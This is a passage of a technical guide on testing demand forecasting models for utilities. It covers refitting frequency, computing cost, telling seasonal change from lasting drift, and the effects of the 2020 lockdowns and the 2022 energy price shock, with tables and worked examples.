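Vasulkar and colleagues went further and refitted their local models every day. Over the 57 test days, XGBoost had an MAE of 22.45 kWh and the pretrained TimesFM 19.97 kWh. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 5.14 kWh in favour of TimesFM to 0.13 kWh in favour of XGBoost, so even with daily refitting it was unclear which was better. They resampled single days, which ignores the correlation between neighbouring days, so the true interval is probably wider. The study did not include XGBoost without refitting, so we can't tell from it how much the daily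 refits helped.

A pretrained model needs no training period, so a developer can score it on almost the whole record. Vasulkar and colleagues could therefore start their 566-day comparison with only one week of past load. TimesFM's MAE was 20.25 kWh in winter, 19.92 in spring, 13.98 in autumn and 9.89 in summer. Its overall MAE was 16.60 kWh, compared with 19.97 in the February and March test. Weekly persistence improved by the same proportion, so the longer period was easier to forecast.

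In the heat study, Ramachandran and colleagues supplemented their 52-week test with a year-by-year experiment. They trained the model on the first year of a record and forecast the second, then trained on the first two years and forecast the third, and so on to the end. Within each test year the model stayed fixed. They used three data sets:

| Data set | Record | Test years |
|---|---|---|
| Brønderslev, three districts | 2016 to 2019 | 3 |
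| Flensburg, a German city | 2017 to 2024 | 7 |
| Aalborg, 3,021 Danish homes | 2018 to 2020 | 2 |

This design can measure how much the score varies from one year to the next, which a single final block can't. Flensburg's seven test years allow a rough estimate. But the training history also grows with each test year, so the effects of a harder year and a better-trained model can cancel out. This may be why the median error in one Brønderslev district hardly changed over the years. Repeating the experiment with a constant one-year training history would show the effect of the test year alone.

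The first step of such an experiment is the weakest. The network has about 77 million parameters, and the first year supplies at most 366 daily examples. If the researchers used their usual 80:20 split within that year, the first model's training data ended in mid-October and included no days from November or December. A poor score in the first test year may therefore be due more to the short history than to the method. Aalborg has only two test years, and the second is the pandemic year 2020, which the same researchers excluded from the Brønderslev data.

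### How often refitting pays

The most detailed evidence on refitting frequency comes from retail sales. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten models, each trained on all series together, on daily sales of Walmart products (28,298 series) and weekly sales of online retailers (15,053 series). The test covered a year, with a growing training history and a forecast origin at every step. For the daily data, he compared ten refitting intervals from 7 to 364 days, the longest of which meant no refitting during the test.

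For nine of the ten models, refitting less often hardly affected point forecast accuracy. Even without refitting, the error was less than 5% higher than with weekly refits. On the weekly data, refitting less often slightly improved the forecasts. Forecasts of the whole range of outcomes were more sensitive to refitting frequency. On the Walmart data, they got worse for every model as the time between refits grew, although the difference was negligible as long as refits remained fairly frequent. A water company that uses the upper end of the forecast range to set its reserve should therefore check that part of the forecast separately.

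Zanotti attributes the small effect to stable demand in both data sets, which had no strong trends or lasting changes. This may also explain why his result differs from the gain that Hertel and colleagues found for load, since load on a low-voltage feeder can change abruptly when a few homes install heat pumps or solar panels. A model trained on thousands of series also depends less on the latest readings from any one series than a model of a single district does. The retail result therefore suggests only that refitting more often than monthly is rarely urgent while demand is stable.

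Frequent refitting can also make forecasts jump. If a utility forecasts Friday's demand on Monday and again on Tuesday, a refit in between can change the forecast even though nothing relevant has happened, and the operator may have to revise the pump schedule. In *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) found that successive forecasts for the same date were as consistent or more consistent when models were refitted less often, on the two retail data sets and 4,227 daily series from other fields. This is a further argument against daily refitting for week-ahead planning.

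### The cost of refitting

Hertel and colleagues measured computing times on one machine with a fast graphics processor. The table shows the time for a single fit and for a whole year with 12 monthly fits and a forecast every hour.

| Model | One fit, state grid | Whole year, state grid | One fit, 200 feeders | Whole year, 200 feeders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 10 min | 2.1 h | 49 min | 10.0 h |
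| Transformer | 12 min | 2.4 h | 94 min | 19.1 h |
| LightGBM | 19 min | 3.7 h | 10.1 h | 121.5 h |
| Chronos-2 | None | 0.2 h | None | 27.2 h |

For a single series, computing time is no reason to avoid refitting, since seven refits of the Transformer in a half-year test would take less than an hour and a half. For many series, it can be a reason, depending on the method. LightGBM needs a separate model for each feeder and each of the 96 hours ahead, or 19,200 models per refit. Chronos-2 needs no fitting, but producing a year of forecasts for the feeders takes longer than fitting the Transformer 12 times and producing all of the Transformer's forecasts.

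Computing time rises steeply if the developer chooses the settings again at every refit. Hertel and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings per model. Repeating that search for each of 12 monthly refits would require 1,200 fits, which would take about 79 days for the Transformer on the feeders. Daily refitting also adds many fits during validation. Vasulkar and colleagues tried 96 combinations for XGBoost, refitting each one daily over 90 validation days, for a total of 8,640 fits before the test began. This was practical because XGBoost fits quickly on one building. For slower models, it is more sensible to choose the settings once, before the test, and refit only the parameters.

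Some developers save time by refitting only the models that are quick to train, which can bias the comparison. In the Erbil study, Neupane refitted the statistical models and decision trees every 28 days but trained the deep networks only once. He used the 180 days before the test to decide when to stop training, so by the last test day the networks' newest training data were probably 539 days old. Week-ahead, the best network had a scaled error of 0.691, against 0.683 for exponential smoothing, a classical method that weights recent days most heavily. The different refitting schedules could explain a gap this small. The gap is also smaller than the variation between networks trained from different random starting points, which had a standard deviation as high as 0.016 for some networks.

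Refitting the model during a half-year test still leaves 182 daily errors, with the same correlation between neighbouring days. With a 365-day training window and a refit every 28 days, successive models also share 337 days of training data, or 92%. Treating the seven periods between refits as seven independent tests would therefore make the result look more certain than it is. A developer gains independent evidence only by testing over more seasons and years, which refitting makes possible when the record is long enough.

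### When a fixed model is the right test

A fixed final block is the right test when the utility will use the model without refitting it. Many small utilities buy a model and leave it alone until someone notices a problem, so the error of a refitted model is irrelevant to them. In that case, the test should be as long as the model's planned service life. A half-year test measures the error of a model that is at most six months old (or about eight, if the validation data are not used for fitting), so it is weak evidence of the model's error in the second year of a contract.

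If the utility plans to refit every month, testing a fixed model will misestimate forecast accuracy, probably making it look worse than it will be. In the two-year example, the newest training data are on average about 146 days old during the test if the developer doesn't refit after validation, but about two weeks old if the developer refits on all available data every 28 days. The fixed test also evaluates only one set of parameters. Because the utility will replace its parameters every month, it needs to know how well the whole procedure works, including the validation step and the choice of history. The Italian water competition came close to testing this, since teams could retrain their models before each of the four test weeks.

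For pretrained models with fixed weights, and for simple references such as weekly persistence, there is nothing to refit and the two designs coincide.

A developer who doesn't yet know how the utility will maintain the model can run both designs on the same 182 days, with the same origins and settings, and apply the block bootstrap to the differences between the daily errors of the fixed and refitted models. If the interval excludes zero and the gain is worth the work, the utility should plan for monthly refits. If the gain is small and the interval includes zero, a yearly refit is probably enough to start with. Repeating the test with the refitting dates moved by two weeks takes another seven fits and shows whether the preferred model depends on the choice of dates.

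A published score is useful only if the paper also gives the number of fits, the length of the history and the date of the newest training data. Without these details, two papers can both report a "rolling-origin" error on the last 26 weeks when one refitted the model 182 times and the other never did. A paper can give all three in one sentence.

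## Telling a seasonal change from a lasting one

In a test that runs from July to December, a model's error often grows towards the end. The model may handle cold weather badly, in which case more winters in the training data would help. Or customers may have changed their habits since the cut date, in which case only newer data would help.

### Changed conditions and changed response

Let $X$ be a model's inputs, such as temperature, hour and holidays, and let $y$ be demand. Between the history and the test, the mix of inputs $P(X)$ can change, and so can the demand that follows from given inputs, $P(y\mid X)$. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) defines a change in $P(X)$ alone as covariate shift and a change in $P(y\mid X)$ alone as concept shift, and warns that researchers use these terms inconsistently. Ten extra days of frost change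 $P(X)$. If customers install heat pumps, electricity demand on a frosty day rises, which changes $P(y\mid X)$. Drift is a change in $P(y\mid X)$ that doesn't reverse with the seasons.

Weather and demand often change together. *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (2024) compares training and test data for a university building in Tampere, Finland. The mean outdoor temperature was 6.24°C in the training period and 5.55°C in the test period, and heat consumption had also drifted. Comparing each variable separately doesn't show whether the building used more heat than the cooler weather explains.

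A missing input can also make an ordinary seasonal change look like drift. If a model's only input is the hour, the relationship between hour and demand appears to change every autumn, because demand at 8 a.m. rises as the weather cools. Once temperature is also an input, most of this shows up as a change in the weather rather than in how demand responds to it.

### A small model of demand and temperature

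Suppose that a town's daily electricity demand, in MWh, follows

$$y = a + b\cdot\max(0,\;15-T)$$

where $T$ is the day's mean temperature in °C. Let $a=200$ and $b=8$, so that demand is 200 MWh on a warm day and 320 MWh at 0°C. Random day-to-day variation has a standard deviation of 6 MWh.

If the developer fits this model only to summer days above 15°C, the second term is always zero. Every value of $b$ then fits equally well, and the data can't determine it. A few cool days hardly help. With $x=\max(0,15-T)$, the standard error of the estimated slope is

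$$\text{SE}(\hat b)=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random variation. For 80 days at or above 15°C and 10 days at 14°C, this gives about 2, so the estimate could easily be anywhere from 4 to 12. The forecast for a day at 0°C could then be anywhere from 260 to 380 MWh.

With a full year of data, in which $x$ has a standard deviation of about 6 degrees, the standard error of the slope $b$ falls to 0.05, which moves the forecast at 0°C by only about 1.5 MWh either way. An unusually cold December does not harm this model's forecasts as long as $b$ stays the same and the relationship stays linear.

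Real models are less reliable in unusual weather, because their training data includes few such days and they may have learned the wrong relationship between weather and demand. In the five grids that Debnath and Mia studied, an ordinary LSTM's ranges, meant to contain actual demand 90% of the time, did so only 64.7% of the time in heatwaves and 67.2% in cold snaps. Debnath and Mia's own model, which estimates its uncertainty differently, reached 89.6% and 90.1%.

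### Reading the test errors

The error is actual demand minus forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. The table shows the small model's errors in MWh on three test days, without the random variation.

| Situation | 20°C in July | 10°C in October | 0°C in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on a full year, nothing changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted on summer only, with $b$ estimated at 4 | 0 | +20 | +60 |
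| New heat pumps raise $b$ from 8 to 10 | 0 | +10 | +30 |
| A data centre adds 20 MWh a day | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Households turn heating down, so the threshold falls to 14°C | 0 | -8 | -8 |

In a plot of forecast error against temperature, the data centre shifts all the errors by the same amount, while the heat pumps make them grow with each degree of cold. But the summer-only model produces the same pattern as the heat pumps, so the plot can't show whether the model lacked winter data or the town has changed.

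In a test from July to December, the days get colder as the date advances. Heat pumps installed in July add no forecast error until the heating season, when the error appears to grow steadily with the date, as it would if a data centre were opening in stages. Comparing days at the same temperature separates the two causes. On 10°C days, the error from heat pumps is the same in December as in October, whereas the error from a data centre that is still growing is larger in December.

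When comparing the same weeks a year apart, the developer should match days by temperature as well as by date. If the town used 320 MWh at 0°C last December and the same this December, its response to temperature hasn't changed and the error comes from the model. If it used 350 MWh this December, the response has changed. With ten comparable days in each year, the difference between years would typically vary by about 3 MWh by chance, or somewhat more if the days are close together. This comparison requires a record that includes an earlier winter.

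Comparing the model with weekly persistence, which repeats the load from a week earlier, helps tell a seasonal change from a lasting one. When the data centre opens, persistence is 20 MWh too low for one week and then correct, while the fixed model stays 20 MWh too low. In a sudden cold spell, 10 degrees colder than the week before, persistence is off by 80 MWh and a well-fitted model has no error. The developer should therefore divide the model's error by persistence's error each week. A ratio that rises and stays high suggests a change in how demand relates to the model's inputs, or a season missing from the training data. The ratio rises less for models that take recent load as an input, because they partly adjust to the change.

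Automatic drift detectors can also mistake a seasonal change for a lasting one. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* reports alarms from a detector called KSWIN, which compares recent readings with older ones, on a growing heat network of 11 buildings in Munich. KSWIN raised 65 alarms in 2021 and between 26 and 31 in each of the next three years. The network did change, but alarms this frequent probably reflect ordinary weather and seasons as well. Running the detector on the errors of a model that already includes temperature should give fewer false alarms.

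### The lockdowns of 2020

The French lockdown is a clear case of a changed response. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) trained models of national load on data from 2012 to August 2019. Their basic model was a GAM, the main forecasting tool of the French supplier EDF. They compared it with versions that used a Kalman filter to update the model's parameters after each observation. The table gives the MAPE in percent.

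| Model | 1 Sep 2019 to 15 Mar 2020 | 16 Mar to 15 Apr 2020 | 16 Apr to 7 Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed GAM | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| GAM with Kalman filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Same, with a break allowed at the lockdown | not applicable | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| GAM that treats every day as a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Weighted combination of all models | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

The first period is slightly longer than a half-year. A developer who had finished a final-block test on 15 March would have reported an error of 1.39%, and could not have known from the test that the error would be three and a half times as large over the next month.

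The fixed GAM kept forecasting too much load even though the previous day's load was one of its inputs. It had learned the usual changes between days, such as the rise from Sunday to Monday, but in lockdown every day resembled a Saturday. When Obst and colleagues let the parameters adjust, the weight on the previous day's load fell for Mondays and rose for Saturdays. The Saturday model was poor by itself, but adding it to the combination cut the error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%, because its low forecasts offset the high forecasts of the other models.

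They also used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, to adjust the French model in advance. On the first two days this cut the RMSE from 3,005 MW to 1,984 MW. By the last period the Italian adjustment was making the forecasts worse, with a MAPE of 6.09%, because Italian demand had recovered faster than French demand. Data from a lockdown elsewhere is useful for a few days, but it doesn't replace local data over a longer period.

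A lockdown would empty the office in area B of the Brønderslev study and keep people at home in the mostly residential control district. The resulting changes in water demand could partly cancel in the town's total, so a water utility should look at each district's forecast errors separately.

The Panama test in *A Lightweight Multi-View Approach to Short-Term Load Forecasting* shows how hard it can be to attribute forecast errors to an event like the pandemic. In the first half of 2020, the paper's own model had a day-ahead MAPE of 6.65%, against 3.69% for the best competitor. The researchers attribute this to the pandemic, because their model relies on the load from a week and a year earlier, before demand dropped. This is plausible, but the same model did even worse relative to the best competitor on American data ending in 2018 (9.69% against 3.49%), so the pandemic can't be the whole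 explanation. Scoring all the models on the first half of 2019 as well would have helped to separate the pandemic's effect from the model's other weaknesses.

### The price shock of 2022

In the winter of 2022 to 2023, French households and firms saved electricity after prices rose and the government asked for savings. Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, measured the change in three steps that any utility could copy:

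1. They fitted a GAM with temperature and calendar inputs to 2014 to 2017, a period before any of the disruptions.
2. They computed its errors from 2018 to March 2023 and used 2018 and 2019 to establish how much they normally vary.
3. They ran an algorithm that looks for dates at which the average error shifts.

The 15-day average error left its normal range only during the lockdowns and the energy-saving winter of 2022–23. The two strongest breaks were on 15 March 2020 and 10 October 2022. From the second break to 1 March 2023, demand was 10.6% below the level expected from temperature and season. The grid operator estimated the drop at 9%.

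The French half-year test in *Forecasting time series with constraints* covered this winter. Repeating the previous day gave a MAPE of 5.5%, the paper's fixed model 3.0%, and a version that kept updating its parameters 1.5%. Comparing the fixed model only with repeating the previous day would not have revealed a problem, because the fixed model was much more accurate. The plot of errors against date showed that the fixed model's forecasts were too high for most of the winter, while the updated version's errors stayed centred near zero.

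Gas demand changed even more. *Natural gas savings in Germany during the 2022 energy crisis* (Ruhnau, Stiewe and colleagues, 2023) separates savings from the effect of weather with a regression that controls for temperature, season and trend. The researchers' institute, the Hertie School (2023), reports that German consumption fell by 23% in the second half of 2022 and that the weather doesn't explain the fall. If a record ends in December 2022, those six months are the held-out final half-year. Clean Energy Wire quotes one of the researchers as saying that savings by households and small firms peaked at 28% in September.

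Comparisons that don't correct for temperature are harder to interpret. The Council of the EU reports that gas demand from August 2022 to January 2023 was 19.2% below the average of the previous five years. That winter was mild, so the weather may explain part of the fall. *Economic impacts of a drastic gas supply shock and short-term mitigation strategies* (2024) reports that Austrian households used about 18% less gas in 2022 than in 2019 to 2021, partly because it was warmer. The researchers had assumed that turning the heating down by about 1°C would save 6%.

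### Heat pumps, solar panels and data centres

Slower changes are easier to miss in a half-year, and they affect different parts of the small model. *Integrated Investment and Policy Planning for Power Systems via Differentiable Scenario Generation* (2026) simulates how heat pumps and building efficiency alter daily load. In its simulation, heat pumps make the load more sensitive to cold and shift its base and peak, while better insulation makes it less sensitive. In the small model, heat pumps raise both $a$ and $b$, and insulation lowers $b$. If a town adds heat pumps and insulation at the same time, $b$ may change little for years.

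Customers' own generation lowers grid load without lowering consumption. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) describes a region in southern Alberta whose grid load fell by 6.5%. Most of the fall came from new generation on customers' sites. Actual consumption fell by only about 0.5%, probably because of the temperature. Solar panels also make grid load depend on sunshine, so a model without that input will have different errors on bright and dull days. Hertel and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of weather inputs in their German data to solar panels behind customers' meters.

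Data centres mainly raise $a$. *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) reports that the US utility Dominion Energy serves about 5 GW of data centres, 15 to 20% of its demand, and that this load depends little on temperature outside summer. Past data-centre load is a poor guide to the next change, because growth depends on hardware, supply chains and policy. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) classes these as factors outside traditional load models. It also warns that forecasters may count one project twice when its developer applies in several places. A utility is better off taking connection dates from its own contracts than waiting to detect them in the test errors.

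### When the final half-year is abnormal

A developer whose last 26 weeks contain a lockdown or a price shock can keep them, drop them, report them separately or add an earlier block to the test.

Ramachandran and colleagues dropped 2020 from their heat study. This suits their aim of comparing kinds of model, because a one-off event could favour one of them by luck, and none of the models had an input that could have indicated a lockdown. It also keeps an exceptional spring out of the yearly pattern that the models learn. They accounted for new connections without dropping data, by dividing each district's load by its number of meters. This works if new customers use about as much heat as existing ones, but an estate of well-insulated homes would still lower the average.

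Dropping 2020 is arguably a mistake because the utility had to heat the town that year too. A score that leaves it out measures the error in normal times, but the utility also needs to know how quickly the model recovers in abnormal ones. Habits such as working from home may also outlast the pandemic, and dropping the year hides when they began. Finally, a developer who is allowed to drop bad periods after seeing the errors can improve almost any score.

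Keeping the lockdown in the test but publishing only one average is not much better than leaving it out. For the fixed French GAM, a test on the 182 days up to 7 June 2020 would have given a MAPE of about 2.5%, if the 98 days before the lockdown had the average error of their period. That figure is too high for the ordinary winter, when the MAPE was 1.39%, and too low for the first month of lockdown, when it was 4.83%.

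It is better to keep the whole half-year and report the abnormal part separately, with its dates and number of days. The dates should come from a public event, not from the forecast errors, but even then they are rarely exact. Obst and colleagues started the lockdown period a day before the official order because behaviour had already changed, and *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025), a later version of the French savings analysis, puts the break on 4 October 2022 instead of 10 October. Scoring with both dates takes a few minutes.

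The Munich study followed this approach for suspected faults. Its main score covers all of 2024, and a second one leaves out 24 days with non-positive or frozen readings. Leaving out those days lowered the error for 14 of the 15 models but did not change the ranking by CVRMSE (the RMSE divided by the mean load), so the suspected faults did not affect the choice of model.

If the record is long enough, the developer should also test on the same months of an earlier, normal year. The final model has already trained on those months, so this test needs a separate model fitted only to data from before them. The record must cover about 912 days, plus any validation data, to allow a half-year test block in each of two successive years and a full year of training before the first. The earlier score estimates the error in normal times, and the difference between the two scores estimates how much error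 the shock added.

Once the abnormal period becomes training data, the developer must decide again how to handle it. *Automated Spatio-Temporal Weather Modeling for Load Forecasting* (2024) trains on French load from 2018 to 2022, including the pandemic and the start of the energy crisis, and tests on January 2023 to May 2024. Keeping such periods gives the model examples of unusual demand, but without an input that marks them, it may learn that load is normally low in April. They can also be useful for validation. *Forecasting time series with constraints* chooses the settings of its updating model on April and May 2020, more than two years before the test, because those months, like the test period, contained an abrupt break.

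### What a fixed test measures when the model adapts

An adaptive model changes its own parameters during the test. Obst and colleagues kept the GAM's curves and let the Kalman filter adjust a multiplier for each:

$$y_t=\theta_t^{\top}f(x_t)+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta_t$$

Here $f(x_t)$ holds the values of the curves, $\theta_t$ the multipliers, $\varepsilon_t$ the noise in demand and $\eta_t$ the change in the multipliers from one step to the next. If $\eta_t$ is zero, the filter treats eight years of old data as equally relevant, and its error in the first month of lockdown was 4.81%, hardly better than the fixed model's. Allowing the multipliers to change reduced the error to 3.66%.

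The small model shows the trade-off. Suppose that the developer updates only $a$ after each day, moving it by a share $k$ of the latest error:

$$a_{t+1}=a_t+k\,(y_t-\hat y_t)$$

With $k=0.2$, a lasting 10 MWh drop in demand makes the forecast 10 MWh too high on the first day, 2.1 MWh too high after a week of daily updates and 0.4 MWh too high after two weeks. But if demand drops by the same amount for a single holiday, the next day's forecast is 2 MWh too low. A larger $k$ corrects the forecast faster after a lasting change but causes larger errors after a temporary one.

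Pretrained models that adapt only through their recent inputs face the same trade-off. Hertel and colleagues found that Chronos-2 kept forecasting low load in early January, after the holidays had ended. In Munich, giving TabPFN-TS six recent weeks and the same six weeks of the previous year, instead of 12 recent weeks, raised its CVRMSE from 11.69% to 12.69%. This may be because the network was smaller the year before, but losing six recent weeks may also have increased the error.

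Adapting is also harder in extreme weather because there are few examples to learn from, readings may arrive late, and rapid updates can make a model unstable (*Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, 2026).

*DA-LSTM* (Bayram, Aupke and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes passive adaptation, which updates the model at regular intervals, from active adaptation, which updates it when a detector raises an alarm. The Munich study tested active adaptation on eight sets of models first trained on data from 2020, refitting each on the preceding year of data after every KSWIN alarm. The table gives the average CVRMSE.

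| Year | Never refitted | Refitted after each alarm | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 19.96% | 19.09% | 4.4% |
| 2022 | 19.55% | 17.62% | 9.9% |
| 2023 | 22.85% | 19.67% | 13.9% |
| 2024 | 20.69% | 16.89% | 18.4% |

The benefit of refitting grew as the original training year receded, so a half-year test on 2021 would have greatly understated its value by 2024. Over the four years, refitting helped XGBoost most, cutting its error from 30.03% to 19.31%, probably because decision trees can't forecast loads above those in their training data and the load on this network kept growing. Refitting made two simple neural networks worse. The study didn't test refitting on a fixed schedule, so it can't show whether the alarms themselves were useful or whether regular refits would have worked as well.

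A final-block test of an adaptive model is still valid if each update uses only readings that would have arrived by then. The score reflects both the updating rule and the starting parameters, and it holds only if the utility runs the same updates with the same delays. If meter readings arrive three days late in operation, the test should delay them by three days too.

An adaptive model also makes drift harder to see, because its errors can stay small while demand changes a great deal. The parameters change instead, so a developer can save the daily values of $a$ and $b$ during the test and plot them against date. A fall in $a$ in December that reverses in January suggests a holiday effect, while a $b$ that stays above its level from the previous winter suggests a lasting change such as new heat pumps.
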